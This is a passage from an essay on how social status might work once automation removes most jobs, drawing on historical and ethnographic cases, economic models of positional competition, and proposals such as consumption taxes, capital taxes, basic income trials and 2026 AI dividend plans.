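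The women's lives may also have been narrow because of their position in the family. The publisher's summary of Ostrander's book describes them as economically and socially powerful but subservient to their husbands and to their duty to raise children. Most of their money came from marriage or inheritance, and their husbands had jobs, even if only managing the family fortune. In Veblen's terms, these women were displaying leisure on behalf of a household. A woman who depended on her husband's name had reasons to conform that an independent adult with her own income would not have.

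Nearly all the women belonged to the Junior League, an upper-class women's service organisation whose volunteers did useful work despite its closed membership. According to Women's eNews' *Junior League Remakes Itself for the 21st Century* (2000), Mary Harriman, a 19-year-old debutante, founded it in New York in the 1900s and recruited other debutantes to help immigrant families with health, nutrition and literacy. Critics later objected to its upper-class membership and segregation in practice. By 2000, the League was trying to shed its reputation as an enclave, and local leagues were helping victims of domestic violence deal with the courts and homeless people find housing.

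### The West End of Boston

Collier's third case is the Boston neighbourhood that Herbert Gans studied, where loyalty to relatives and childhood friends counted for more than a job. Gans called this a "peer group society". Married couples spent most evenings in one another's apartments, talking until late.

The groups firmly punished promiscuity in women, effeminacy in men and ambition in anyone. Other boys might bully a boy who did too well at school. A family that had moved to a lower-middle-class town told Gans that nobody visited them, because people thought they were rich. Gans liked the West Enders and described a warm, close community, but he found them far more conformist than the middle-class suburbanites of the time.

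This way of life also left them unable to defend their homes when the city demolished the neighbourhood to make way for expensive flats. West Enders opposed the plan, but they distrusted anyone who tried to lead them and had no unions, clubs or parent associations of their own through which to organise.

The West End is better evidence about life with bad jobs than about life without jobs. Gans thought West End families' distrust of outsiders was mostly a sensible response to poverty, since bosses exploited them and politicians ignored them. Their norms loosened as conditions improved, and daughters had more freedom than their mothers, so secure incomes might weaken this kind of conformity. Gans also met the people this way of life suited best, as Collier acknowledges, because those who wanted a career or a suburban house had already left.

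### Other ways to explain the three cases

As Collier notes, no group in her essay lived entirely without work. The cases also lack a comparison. Courtiers answered to an absolute king, the rich wives to their husbands, and the West Enders had little money and few chances to move up. Each of these conditions could produce conformity even among people with careers.

Groups that form around work also exclude people and police their members. Craft unions and professional bodies in the United States long kept out women and black applicants, denying them the standing that came with membership, and workers who crossed a picket line could lose their friends. Work may still allow more freedom than family does, because people can change employers more easily than families.

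Some leisured people earned respect through their achievements. Charles Darwin never held a paid post and lived largely on family money, yet naturalists across Europe admired him for his work. Gershuny notes that Victorian gentlemen took up science, the arts and public administration without pay. Few others had the education and leisure to do this, but many more people might in an automated society with basic incomes and good schools.

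Collier's argument is strongest as a warning about status that depends on one closed group. Her cases do not show that every society without jobs would have only such groups. A West Ender who lost the peer group had few other groups to turn to, but someone who belongs to a choir, a football team and a large family can lose the respect of one group and keep that of the others.

### Citizens of the Gulf states

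Citizens of Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait come closer to being a whole population that lives on income from something other than its own work. Oil and gas revenue pays for their schooling and health care, and helps with their housing. Foreigners do most of the work. Citizens make up only about one in ten residents in Qatar and the Emirates, and about three in ten in Kuwait.

These governments pass on much of the money through jobs. Most citizens who work are on the public payroll, usually with better pay and shorter hours than private firms offer. In Kuwait, roughly four in five employed citizens work for the state. A man may therefore have an office and a title even if his ministry could manage without him. The Gulf is mainly an example of rulers preserving jobs when they could have sent cheques, so it offers little evidence of what happens when citizens stop working.

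Women outnumber men among citizens at university in all three countries. Wealth has not stopped people from studying, but it has weakened one incentive for men, because the army and police offer secure careers without a degree.

In *Bedouins into Bourgeois* (2017), the political scientist Calvert Jones studied how the rulers of the Emirates tried to prepare young citizens for a future with less oil. Reformed schools taught them to be enterprising and public-spirited. Jones found that the schools strengthened national pride more than self-reliance, and that pupils became more convinced that the state owed them a government job. Pride in their citizenship apparently made them feel that they deserved more from the state, but did not make them want to earn their status in private business.

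Citizenship sharply divides people by status. Foreigners can seldom become citizens, however long they stay, and the child of a citizen mother and a foreign father does not usually get citizenship automatically. Since 2024 Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it by marriage. Status also depends on family, tribe and closeness to the ruling house.

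There is much less evidence on what earns one citizen the respect of another, and statistics on employment and schooling cannot supply it. Collier had heard that Gulf men might not be expected to work, but she was still looking for good ethnographic studies of them when she wrote.

### Tribes that share casino profits

Some Native American tribes own casinos and pay part of the profits to every member. Most payments are too small to live on. The Eastern Band of Cherokee in North Carolina began making them in the 1990s. *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Randall Akee and colleagues, 2010) followed families who received roughly $4,000 a year for each adult. By the age of 21, children from the poorest households had about a year more schooling than similar children whose families had not received the money for as long. Their parents did not work less. The tribe also rewarded schooling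 directly by letting young people collect their own savings from the payments at 18, instead of 21, if they had finished high school.

The Shakopee Mdewakanton Sioux in Minnesota, a tribe with a few hundred members, are a more extreme case. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that each adult received about a million dollars a year. The tribe's president said that more than 99 per cent of members were unemployed by choice. The tribe is so small and its members' incomes so high that it is weak evidence about a country on a basic income, and there is hardly any research on how its members rank one another.

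The Pechanga Band in southern California removed more than 200 adults from its membership in 2004 and 2006, in disputes about their ancestry. Its leaders said they were applying the tribe's rules on descent, while those removed blamed casino money.

Money cannot be the only reason tribes remove members, since tribes that pay members very little have also done so. People would still suspect money because each member gets less when the membership grows. If 500 members share $500 million, each gets $1 million, and admitting 100 more people cuts that to about $833,000.

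### Whose work supported them

Status persisted in all of these groups except perhaps the tribes, where the evidence is too thin to say what happened to it.

| Group | What ranked people | What happened to status | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veblen's leisure class | Birth, manners, visible idleness | Hardened, with a taboo on work | Servants, tenants, labourers |
| Versailles courtiers | Birth and the king's favour | Hardened | Peasants |
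| Ostrander's women | Family, clubs, unpaid boards | Moved to volunteering but stayed closed to outsiders | Husbands, employees, servants |
| West Enders | Loyalty to relatives and friends | Moved to the peer group | The West Enders themselves |
| Gulf citizens | Citizenship, family, government post | Partly stayed with jobs, hardened around citizenship | Mostly foreigners |
| Tribes with large payments | Membership, with little evidence on rank among members | Unclear | Largely outsiders employed by casinos |

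Status was most equal in the West End, where nobody lived off anyone else and people distrusted leaders. It was most unequal at Versailles, where birth decided who could compete and the king alone controlled the rewards. This suggests that ownership and power shape status more than the absence of jobs does, but the cases are too few and differ in too many ways to establish it.

A Versailles duke or a Victorian gentleman relied on workers for their labour and also for part of his status, which came from ranking above people who had to work. Machines could replace the workers' labour but not their lower rank, because nobody gains esteem by ranking above a machine. The people at the bottom would have to be other people without jobs.

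Groups that live off others also have something to protect. Ostrander's women guarded their class's privileges, and Gulf citizens share an income that more citizens would dilute. Full automation could weaken this motive, because admitting newcomers would take little from anyone else if machines could easily support them. But the West Enders had no such income to share and still watched one another closely, so abundance would not by itself make groups more tolerant.

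## Whether competition for status gets worse when goods are abundant

Economic growth can give everyone a car, but it can't make everyone rank above their neighbours. The scarcity of high rank doesn't by itself mean that people who had everything else would spend their lives competing for it, as pessimists conclude. An Olympic podium has only three places, for example, and most people never train for one. Competition would get worse only if abundance gave people a reason to spend more on rank and they had no good way to stay out of the competition.

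### Goods that growth cannot multiply

The term "positional good" comes from the economist Fred Hirsch. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), he argued that no amount of growth could satisfy the wish for distinction, exclusive access or positions of leadership. He contrasted these with material goods, whose supply rises with productivity. According to the definition quoted in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*, positional goods are either scarce "in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or get worse through crowding. A house with a harbour view is an example of the first kind, and a quiet beach is an example of the second, because it stops being quiet once everyone can afford to fly there.

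Hirsch's example of education is closer to status than the scarcity of quiet beaches, since a swimmer may want fewer people on a beach without wanting to outrank them. A degree helps a job applicant only if others in the queue have less education. Suppose 100 people want ten good jobs. If ten of them have degrees, all ten graduates get one, but if fifty have degrees, forty graduates miss out and all fifty have paid for their studies. Shaharit's *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016) takes its title from Hirsch's image for this.

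Critics thought Hirsch went too far. Gershuny (*Standing on each other's shoulders?*, 1978) rejected the idea that growth only inflates the price of scarce positional goods. Lee (*Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, 2016) accepts that the supply of some goods is inherently limited but thinks Hirsch drew needlessly gloomy conclusions from this. Hirsch's son Donald, writing 25 years after the book, pointed out that education also makes whole economies more productive, so one person's schooling can benefit others.

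Under full automation, schooling would no longer raise output, which would remove Donald Hirsch's reason for optimism. But people would also stop competing for jobs, so they would lose the main reason to collect more degrees than their rivals. Harbour views would remain scarce, and richer buyers would bid more for them.

### Spending that spreads down the income scale

The American economist Robert Frank argues that spending by the rich raises what everyone else thinks they need. According to *Expenditure Cascades* (Frank, Levine and Dijk, 2014), when one group spends more, people just below them on the income scale adjust their idea of a normal house or car and spend more too, which then affects the group below them. This can happen without envy. Where good schools are in expensive neighbourhoods, parents who don't keep up with other families' spending on houses may have to send their children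 to a worse school.

Some evidence fits this theory. *Income Inequality and Saving* (2012) reports that over three decades the average income of the poorer half of Americans rose by 8 per cent, while their saving rate fell by eight percentage points. In American household data and a comparison of rich countries, people saved less when the incomes around them were higher.

The best natural experiment is evidence against expenditure cascades, in which higher spending by the rich leads poorer households to spend more. Park (2024), in *Do Expenditure Cascades Exist?*, studied the American tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, which favoured high earners. Households with high tax bills increased their spending by about $900 a quarter. If cascades exist, poorer households should then have spent more in states with many high earners, where they had more chance to see the new spending. Park found no sign of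 this, even among households whose incomes were closest to those of the high earners. But the tax cuts were modest, and a state is a large area to use as a proxy for someone's neighbourhood.

British spending on toys hints that a cascade may stop at the poorest families. Donald Hirsch notes that the richest fifth of families more than doubled their real spending on children's toys between 1968 and 1995, while the poorest fifth barely increased theirs. The poorest families may have felt pressure to spend more without having the money to do so.

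### More spending and the same ranks

Hopkins and Kornienko (2004), in *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, model people who care about their rank in visible spending. In the model, everyone spends more on display than they would if they could all agree to hold back. When society gets richer, almost everyone spends more on display, and a person whose income has not changed is worse off.

A simple version shows why. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

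(income − display) × (1 + share of people they outrank),

and that display has no other use. Each person spends on display up to the point where a further unit would cost as much satisfaction as the extra rank would bring. The table shows the result for the person in the middle when incomes are spread evenly over a range.

| Range of incomes | Middle income | Middle person's display | Share of income |
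|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 150 | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| 100 to 300 | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| 75 to 125 | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| 99 to 101 | 100 | 33 | 33% |

If all incomes double, spending on display doubles too, and nobody changes rank. The person in the middle is still better off, because their spending on everything else also doubles. But if that person's income doesn't rise while everyone else's doubles, they fall to the bottom. Under these assumptions, abundance makes display more expensive, but display doesn't take up a larger share of people's income.

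People spend a larger share of their income on display when incomes become more equal. If the next person earns only slightly more, a small extra purchase is enough to overtake them, so everyone has more reason to buy and to fear being overtaken. *Status, Affluence, and Inequality* (2009), a later paper by Hopkins and Kornienko, found that raising the lowest incomes helps the poorest but sharpens competition for people in the middle, who can be worse off even if their own incomes also rise.

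Near-equals would compete hardest in a society where nearly everyone lives on the same basic income, but this prediction depends on people caring only about rank. Hopkins (2021), in *Cardinal Sins?*, explains that in rank models each person's spending depends only on the people below them, so a billionaire's new yacht doesn't affect middle-class spending. This agrees with Park's result but conflicts with Frank's theory. Hopkins then supposes that people mind how far behind others they are. In that case, more inequality can lead many people to spend more on display and make everyone worse off, the opposite of the rank models' prediction.

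Hopkins cites one study that compared the two kinds of concern directly and found that a mixture of both explained its data best. Experiments had not settled the matter by 2020 either, when *Leapfrogging over the Joneses* noted that none had directly shown that reducing inequality makes people save more and consume less.

### How much effort a contest uses up

People can also compete with time or work. In economists' standard model of a contest, a contestant's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. If a prize is worth V to each of n identical contestants, each puts in effort worth V(n − 1)/n².

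Suppose 100 people each value a prize at 100. If all of them put in effort worth 0.5, one who doubled it would raise their chance of winning from 1 to almost 2 per cent, gaining nearly 1 in expected value for an extra 0.5 of effort. Everyone has the same incentive, so effort rises until each person puts in 0.99, for a total of 99. One person wins something worth 100, and the group is better off by only 1. Economists call this loss rent dissipation, and *Rent seeking* (Hillman and Long, 2017) surveys the research on it.

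Dividing the contest saves little unless the new contests are very small.

| Number of contests | Prize in each | Contestants in each | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 50 |

Ten rankings give ten winners instead of one, but the effort of competing still uses up nine-tenths of what the prizes are worth. These figures assume that a smaller title is worth proportionally less. If the best player in each of ten clubs enjoyed the title as much as a single champion would, the prizes would be worth 1,000 and the effort 900, so the group would gain 100 instead of 1. The benefit of Frase's many rankings therefore depends mostly on how much people value winning the smaller ones.

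The model measures effort by what people give up to make it. If automation halved the value of an hour of free time, contestants would put in twice as many hours for the same prize, up to the limit of hours in the day. This is the clearest reason to expect abundance to intensify competition. People with no job and little else to do could practise, post or campaign for far longer than anyone with a job can now.

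But in the model, most people would not get locked in. If 99 rivals each value the prize at 100, their effort adds up to about 99, and anybody who values the prize at less than that does best to put in nothing. Large contests therefore attract only people who want the prize about as much as the keenest competitors do. Those who stay out still rank below the winner, but they spend no effort competing. Staying out would be harder if losing brought contempt, because avoiding contempt would then be part of the prize.

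Contestants also put in less effort when luck plays a larger part in the result. If a contestant needed four times as much effort to double their odds, total effort would fall from 99 to 49.5. Trammell makes a similar point about lawsuits and wars in the Forethought essay. Once both sides in a lawsuit have good lawyers, more spending hardly helps, so richer societies need not spend a growing share of income on law. But if the larger army almost always wins, military spending can keep growing with wealth. Contests for status are likely to intensify more where a small lead decides the result, as in a ranking by number of followers, than where judges' tastes vary.

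### Gambling for a higher place

Competition for status can also create inequality among people who started out equal. Becker, Murphy and Werning (2003), in *The Equilibrium Distribution of Income and the Market for Status*, assume that the number of high-status positions is fixed and that money is more useful to people who hold them. For example, high status may get someone into clubs and circles of friends that are expensive to keep up with.

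Suppose two people have 200 units of goods between them, and a coin toss decides which of them gets high status. Each person's satisfaction is the square root of their goods, doubled for the one with high status. If they split the goods equally, the winner's satisfaction is 20 and the loser's is 10, an average of 15. If the winner also gets 160 of the goods, the winner's satisfaction is 25.3 and the loser's is 6.3, an average of 15.8. Before the toss, both would prefer the unequal split, so they would choose to have unequal goods.

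With ten times as many goods, people would still choose to split them 80 to 20, so abundance does not remove the reason to gamble. Becker and colleagues conclude that redistribution may partly undo itself, because people whose incomes a government has made equal would gamble and become unequal again. Under their assumptions, the gambling makes nobody worse off, judged before the outcome is known, and a planner who wanted to maximise total satisfaction would choose the same inequality. That last result does not hold if status comes automatically from income rank, because everyone who wins then pushes somebody else down.

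The argument works only if high status makes money more useful. If people enjoyed status and goods separately, they might draw lots for high rank but would share the goods equally. Machines that made entertaining, travel and fine clothes almost free could weaken this link, because a person of high rank would no longer need much money to live up to it. The evidence from gambling is indirect. Few families above the lowest incomes spend more than a small fraction of their money on lotteries. Becker and colleagues reply that better-off people gamble through risky careers and new companies, which pay better than lottery tickets and also give everyone else new products and treatments. If machines ran the companies, people who wanted to gamble for status might have only lotteries and speculation left.

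### The people someone compares themselves with

The spending and gambling models mostly rank everyone together, but people compare themselves mainly with those they know or live near. In *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), Erzo Luttmer found that among Americans with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy, especially if they often socialised with those neighbours. Peter Kuhn and colleagues (2011) found that people in the Netherlands who lived next door to lottery winners became more likely to buy a new car.

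People compare themselves mainly with those around them, which limits the harm that distant fortunes can do to most people's sense of their own rank. Neighbours would still compete, and those with the same basic income would be near-equals, who compete hardest in Hopkins and Kornienko's model. The pressure would be greatest where people could not easily leave their group, as in the West End of Boston.

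People can also change what they compare. *Status Pivoting* (2020) argues that people who meet someone of higher status often come to believe that success in one area comes at the expense of success in another, and display their own strengths instead of trying to catch up. Someone with a richer colleague might decide that rich people neglect their health, and start posting their running times. This makes a low rank in any one contest easier to live with, but people may also start competing in a new one.

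### Respect for many, and contests that help outsiders

Respect doesn't have to be as scarce as rank, because one person can gain it without another losing it. Two friends can admire each other, one for her patience and the other for his cooking. The men in the Rohingya camps felt more respected at home after getting a job, and their gain didn't require any relative to feel less respected. Although someone always had to rank last, prestige ratings in the United States also rose slightly on average over 25 years.

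Attention limits how much respect people can give. A person can be polite to everybody but can follow only so many people's achievements. This limit matters most to those who want admiration from strangers, since a million people cannot each have a million admirers who know their work. Someone who wants a dozen people to think well of them is less affected.

Some contests for rank leave other people better off. In *Some status games are worth playing*, Henderson discusses the economist Roger Congleton's argument that the usual picture of a rat race misses this. When scientists race to make a discovery, they publish results that everybody can use, whereas neighbours who compete over the size of their hedges mostly block each other's light. Henderson concludes that people may keep wanting status but can change what earns it.

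*Polycentric status contests* (2026) presents a model in which markets tend to break the worst status contests into rival hierarchies and turn some of them into more useful competitions for prestige. The paper criticises governments for often propping up hierarchies that have a monopoly. The model's prediction is theoretical, and full automation would remove many of the contests' useful by-products, because a scientist racing to make a discovery would lose to a machine. Useful contests might survive in neighbourly help or local theatre, if people still wanted other people to provide them.

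In Amegashie (2024), people can compete for status usefully, by producing wealth, or wastefully, by putting effort into taking it from others. When status becomes more important, their choice depends on how secure property is, how many contestants there are and what else they could do with their time. Amegashie also finds that if a few people start to care more about status, others respond even though their own tastes have not changed. If human effort no longer produced wealth, only taking it from others would remain. Secure property rights would then matter more, although they would also protect the owners' position.

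### A tax on consumption

Frank's remedy is a progressive tax on consumption. Each household would report its income and savings and pay tax on the difference, at rates that rise with the amount. A family that earned $200,000 and saved $50,000 would pay tax on $150,000. The aim is to make display more expensive for everyone at once, so that no household has to cut back while others keep spending.

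A tax on showy goods could reduce the resources used in competing for status. Suppose people spend a total of 99 on showy goods to compete for a prize worth 100. If a tax doubles the price of these goods, people still spend 99, but only 49.5 pays for the goods. The other 49.5 goes to the government, which can return it or spend it on something useful. Everyone's chance of winning stays the same.

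Whether everyone would gain depends on their motives. In Hopkins's model, if people enjoy being ahead and dislike being behind, the best level of restraint makes everyone better off, including the rich. If people dislike being behind but don't enjoy being ahead, the rich lose, like a factory charged for pollution that harms only people downstream, and would have good reason to oppose the tax.

It also matters whether the status goods are in fixed supply. Becker and colleagues point out that people waste little when they compete for diamonds, gold or old paintings, because their bids only move money to the sellers. The waste comes from producing more things whose main use is to outdo others. Machines could produce such things cheaply in enormous quantities, so the tax might prevent a lot of waste, though the waste would matter less in a rich society. Another idea, from Hirsch, was to share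 out the goods that are in fixed supply. His son Donald suggests giving every Londoner the same number of vouchers for road space, and perhaps letting people sell them. That could work for roads and beaches, but not for status, because a voucher cannot put someone ahead of everybody else.

A post on the blog Overcoming Bias argues that Frank has no evidence that the activities he wants to tax involve more wasteful competition than those he wants to subsidise. A reader added that some positional spending, such as on education, also benefits others, so a government might do better to encourage it. A consumption tax also exempts saving, so it would miss people who compete over the size of their fortunes and could even help the largest fortunes grow.

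The tax also wouldn't affect much of the competition among people without fortunes. Somebody who practises the violin for ten hours a day, or spends the day trying to gain followers, buys hardly anything. The tax could cover paid advertising, but the hours would be hard to tax. It might even push people from competing with money to competing with time. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how they used the time, since boasting produces much less of lasting value than practising the violin.

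A consumption tax is even less able to change rank based on ancestry, because nobody can buy ancestors. Becker and colleagues expect incomes to look more equal in societies where families hand down status, because people there spend less on acquiring it. People can still waste effort defending an inherited rank, as the dukes at Versailles did with their lawsuits over hats and heraldic emblems. A government could reduce that waste more directly by attaching no privileges to descent, as France did when it ended its nobles' privileges in 1789.

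## Spreading income and ownership

A tax on lavish spending would leave the machines with the people who already own them. Other proposals would distribute the income from machines to everybody else, or spread ownership. Either could prevent poverty. Their effect on social status depends partly on the form the money takes, because people may think differently of a relief payment, a pension and a shareholder's dividend even when the amounts are equal.

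### A worldwide tax on capital

Trammell and Patel want every country to tax capital at rates that rise steeply with wealth. They accept that a consumption tax could also even out spending. But it would leave ownership with a few people, and they want to spread what they call "real power" as well as income. Meade argued that property makes people independent, which suggests that spreading ownership would matter for social status too.

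They think such a tax would be easier to justify after full automation than now. Governments let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage hard work and enterprise, and that reason disappears once machines supply both. People also tend to see income from inherited wealth as less deserved than a salary.

A country that acted alone would probably fail, because owners can invest abroad without moving there. Suppose an investor has the same amount of capital in two countries and one raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are but puts all new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of it as the other after roughly a decade. If capital earns 100 per cent, this takes less than a year. Automation would also remove the need for skilled workers, which now ties investment to particular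 places, so robot factories could run in an empty desert, in international waters or in space.

Large countries can currently punish tax havens. In 2010 the United States made Switzerland abandon its banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from America. But if an automated tax haven attracted most new investment, it might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel have only a "tenuous hope" that AI will help governments monitor one another and keep their promises.

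The tax would also slow growth, and by more than a similar tax does today, because an automated economy grows mainly by reinvesting. Suppose machines return 20 per cent a year and their owners reinvest nine-tenths of that. The stock of machines is then more than five times as large after ten years. If a tax takes half the return and the people who receive the money spend it, the stock grows to a little more than double. People who own nothing would still prefer the tax, because it gives them half the income of the smaller economy and without it they would have no income.

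Before full automation, the case for the tax is less clear. Atolia, Holland and Kreamer (2025), in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, modelled a period of automation in the United States and found that even workers would do best if the government lowered taxes on capital and paid out less. The policy benefited workers as much as a 0.7 per cent rise in their consumption would, and entrepreneurs as much as a 21.6 per cent rise. Workers who care how far behind they are might reject the policy because entrepreneurs gain so much more.

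Some taxes would do less damage. Trammell and Patel favour taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, because about half of what people leave is money they had meant to spend before they died. Taxing inheritances should therefore do less to discourage saving. Owners cannot move land abroad, but income from natural resources is only about 5 per cent of total income, which limits what a tax on it could raise. A government could also require the very rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American law already requires of charitable foundations.

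Even a successful tax might change most people's rank very little, since people compare themselves mainly with their neighbours. It would improve their standing mainly by making fewer of them dependent on a handful of owners.

### The claim that most people would be fine anyway

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil are far less worried in *Life after work* (2025). They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the question. They agree that wages would probably collapse, but think rent, dividends and pensions would buy far more once machines had made goods cheap and plentiful.

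They calculate that if American output rose tenfold and tax revenue rose with it, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. They expect voters to get something like this because public social spending in developed countries has risen from under 10 per cent of national income a century ago to between 15 and 35 per cent now. They argue that the rich would already have blocked redistribution if they could.

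The calculation assumes that tax revenue keeps pace with output. Governments now raise much of their revenue by taxing wages, so they would have to tax capital instead, which brings back the problem of capital moving abroad. Investment income would not reach everyone either, since 42 per cent of Americans own no shares.

Barnett and colleagues also make an argument about prosperity that bears on standing. Children once worked on farms and in factories because their families needed the money. As families grew richer, societies began to see childhood as a time for school and play, and then banned most child labour. Nobody now thinks less of a ten-year-old for not having a job. In the same way, future societies might see human labour as unnecessary or even inhumane.

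The example shows that a whole category of people can stop working without disgrace. But children have little authority, and adults judge them partly by what they may become. An adult excused from work in the same way might escape blame but still have little authority.

### Basic income or slower automation

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with no requirement to work. One alternative is to slow automation to preserve wages. *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2023) compares the two in a model where machines gradually take over every task, though at any given date some tasks remain for people.

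In the model, people need every task done, so the tasks that machines cannot yet do become more valuable as everything else becomes cheap. If automation is slow enough, this keeps workers' share of income stable for ever. Above a certain speed, so many workers compete for the remaining tasks that the owners' share rises towards 100 per cent, an outcome Bond and Kremens call capital dominance. Workers' consumption still grows, but more slowly than the owners'.

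They conclude that taxing capital income to pay for a basic income is a better response than holding automation back. Both policies slow growth, but a government that holds back automation also gives up output it could have shared.

They also estimate that automation in the United States is too slow to produce capital dominance. One estimate uses the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 forecast that AI will disrupt tasks worth about 5 per cent of national output in ten years. With a typical value for how easily one task can replace another, their formula puts the threshold for capital dominance at 13 per cent or more. That margin is not wide, given how much AI agents have improved since the forecast.

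The comparison between the two policies leaves out social status. People in the model want goods and free time, so they dislike work and are better off when a cheque replaces their wage. If a job also gives people status, slowing automation protects something that a basic income does not replace. The result is a good argument about income, but it does not show which policy is better overall.

### What the cash trials found

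Several trials have paid people in rich countries a regular sum without requiring them to work. OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, helped to fund, ran the largest recent American one. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen ran a German trial with researchers from the DIW institute in Berlin, and the results came out in April 2025. Finland's government ran an earlier trial with unemployed people in 2017 and 2018.

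| | OpenResearch | German pilot | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| People paid | 1,000 | 122 | 2,000 |
| Who they were | Poorer adults aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois | Adults aged 21 to 40 living alone on middling incomes | Unemployed people aged 25 to 58 |
| Payment | $1,000 a month for three years | €1,200 a month for three years | €560 a month for two years |
| Work | Slightly less | No less | Slightly more |
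| Wellbeing | Better in the first year, then back to normal | Better | Better |

OpenResearch chose the recipients at random and paid a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. They spent most of the extra time on leisure and did not move into better jobs. Their stress fell sharply at first, but the improvement was gone by the second year.

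The Germans who got the money kept working about 40 hours a week on average, as the comparison group did. They were more likely to change jobs and more satisfied with their work and lives. They also slept more, saw more of their friends and felt more in control of their lives. Of these results, the sense of control is the closest to self-respect. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 122 recipients, and young people who live alone may find it easier than parents to take risks with a job.

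The Finnish trial is the most useful for studying social standing because its payment equalled the basic unemployment benefit, so recipients gained little money unless they found work. The main difference was that they could keep the payment without looking for a job or reporting to an official. They rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10 on average, against 6.8 for people on the ordinary benefit, and trusted other people and institutions more. But only about a third of recipients and a fifth of the others answered the survey, so the gap may partly reflect who chose to reply.

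None of these trials shows what neighbours thought of the recipients. Among the Rohingya refugees, a job raised men's sense of their rank at home, but the same money without a job did not. In all three rich-country trials, the payments were temporary and recipients lived among people who worked. Someone who knows the money will stop in three years has good reason to keep a job, so the small effects on work are weak evidence of what a lifelong payment would do, and even weaker evidence of what would happen in a society with few jobs.

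### A relief payment or an owner's dividend

A means-tested benefit goes only to people who prove their income is low enough. A universal payment goes to everyone, and the government recovers it through taxes from those who don't need it. The two can leave every person with the same amount of money. In the table, a 40 per cent tax on all earnings pays for a universal payment of $12,000. The means-tested version cuts a $12,000 benefit by 40 cents for each dollar earned and taxes only earnings above $30,000, also at 40 per cent.

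| Earnings | Universal payment | Means-tested benefit | Final income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Gets 12,000, pays nothing | Gets 12,000, pays nothing | $12,000 |
| $20,000 | Gets 12,000, pays 8,000 | Gets 4,000, pays nothing | $24,000 |
| $100,000 | Gets 12,000, pays 40,000 | Gets nothing, pays 28,000 | $72,000 |

A clerk, and perhaps the neighbours, can tell the first person from the third under the means test, whereas everyone gets the same cheque under the universal payment. Any difference in stigma between the two policies must therefore come from their form.

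An experiment in Kenya suggests that the stigma people expect from receiving aid depends partly on how the aid is described. In *Toward a science of delivering aid with dignity*, Catherine Thomas, Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2020) gave cash to 565 people in poor districts of Nairobi with one of three randomly chosen explanations. People told that the money was to help them support their community expected less stigma than those told it was to relieve poverty, and they were more likely to choose a video on business skills over an entertaining one. The payment was small and the researchers measured people's responses immediately, so the effects of the wording might not last.

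Since 1982, Alaska has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children, from a fund it started in 1976 with part of its oil revenue. The fund holds about $89 billion, and the dividend was $1,000 in 2025. Residents apply as Alaskans and don't have to show hardship, and a millionaire gets the same amount as a cleaner. When the state asked voters in 1999 whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, 83 per cent said no. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had not reduced employment overall, although part-time work rose.

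The idea of a common inheritance probably explains much of this, since recipients can regard the money as their share of oil they already owned. But when everybody gets the same cheque, nobody earns respect by getting it, so a dividend can remove a source of shame without replacing the esteem of a good job. Alaskans also don't live on $1,000 a year. If most adults lived entirely on the dividend while a minority still worked and paid tax, workers might come to see it as welfare.

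The dividend is also a weaker legal right than a shareholder's. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the yearly payment. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half to help close a budget gap, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend had to compete with other state spending for funding.

### The proposals of 2026

The idea of a dividend from AI moved from essays to a bill in June 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of half their stock into a public fund (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Roll Call (2026) reports that the threshold for the tax is $200 million in annual sales and judges the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

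At the valuations of the time, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. Paying out 5 per cent a year would give every American slightly more than $1,000, about the same as Alaska's dividend. Paying $1,000 a month would require a fund about twelve times as large. Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would not owe anyone money, but a fund that owned half of the companies' shares would bear half of any fall in their value, and the dividend would halve if share prices did.

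Sanders justifies the public's claim much as Alaskans justify theirs. He argues that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity", so the public is collecting a return on something it made. If people accepted this, the payment would carry less stigma than a payment to the unemployed. People might even take some pride in it because, unlike oil, the writing and pictures in the training data are their own work.

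AI companies have also made proposals. In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper of policy ideas meant as a starting point for discussion. It proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake, including people with no investments (Noema, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). AI companies would provide part of the initial money, according to The Next Web (2026). The paper also suggests shifting taxes toward capital, including higher taxes on top capital gains and corporate income (Fortune, 2026).

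Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5 per cent, it would extend existing investment accounts to more people and let those accounts hold shares in AI companies. At 10 per cent, it would expand unemployment insurance. It would consider a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund or other ways of sharing company stock only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels, and it presents these options with less certainty.

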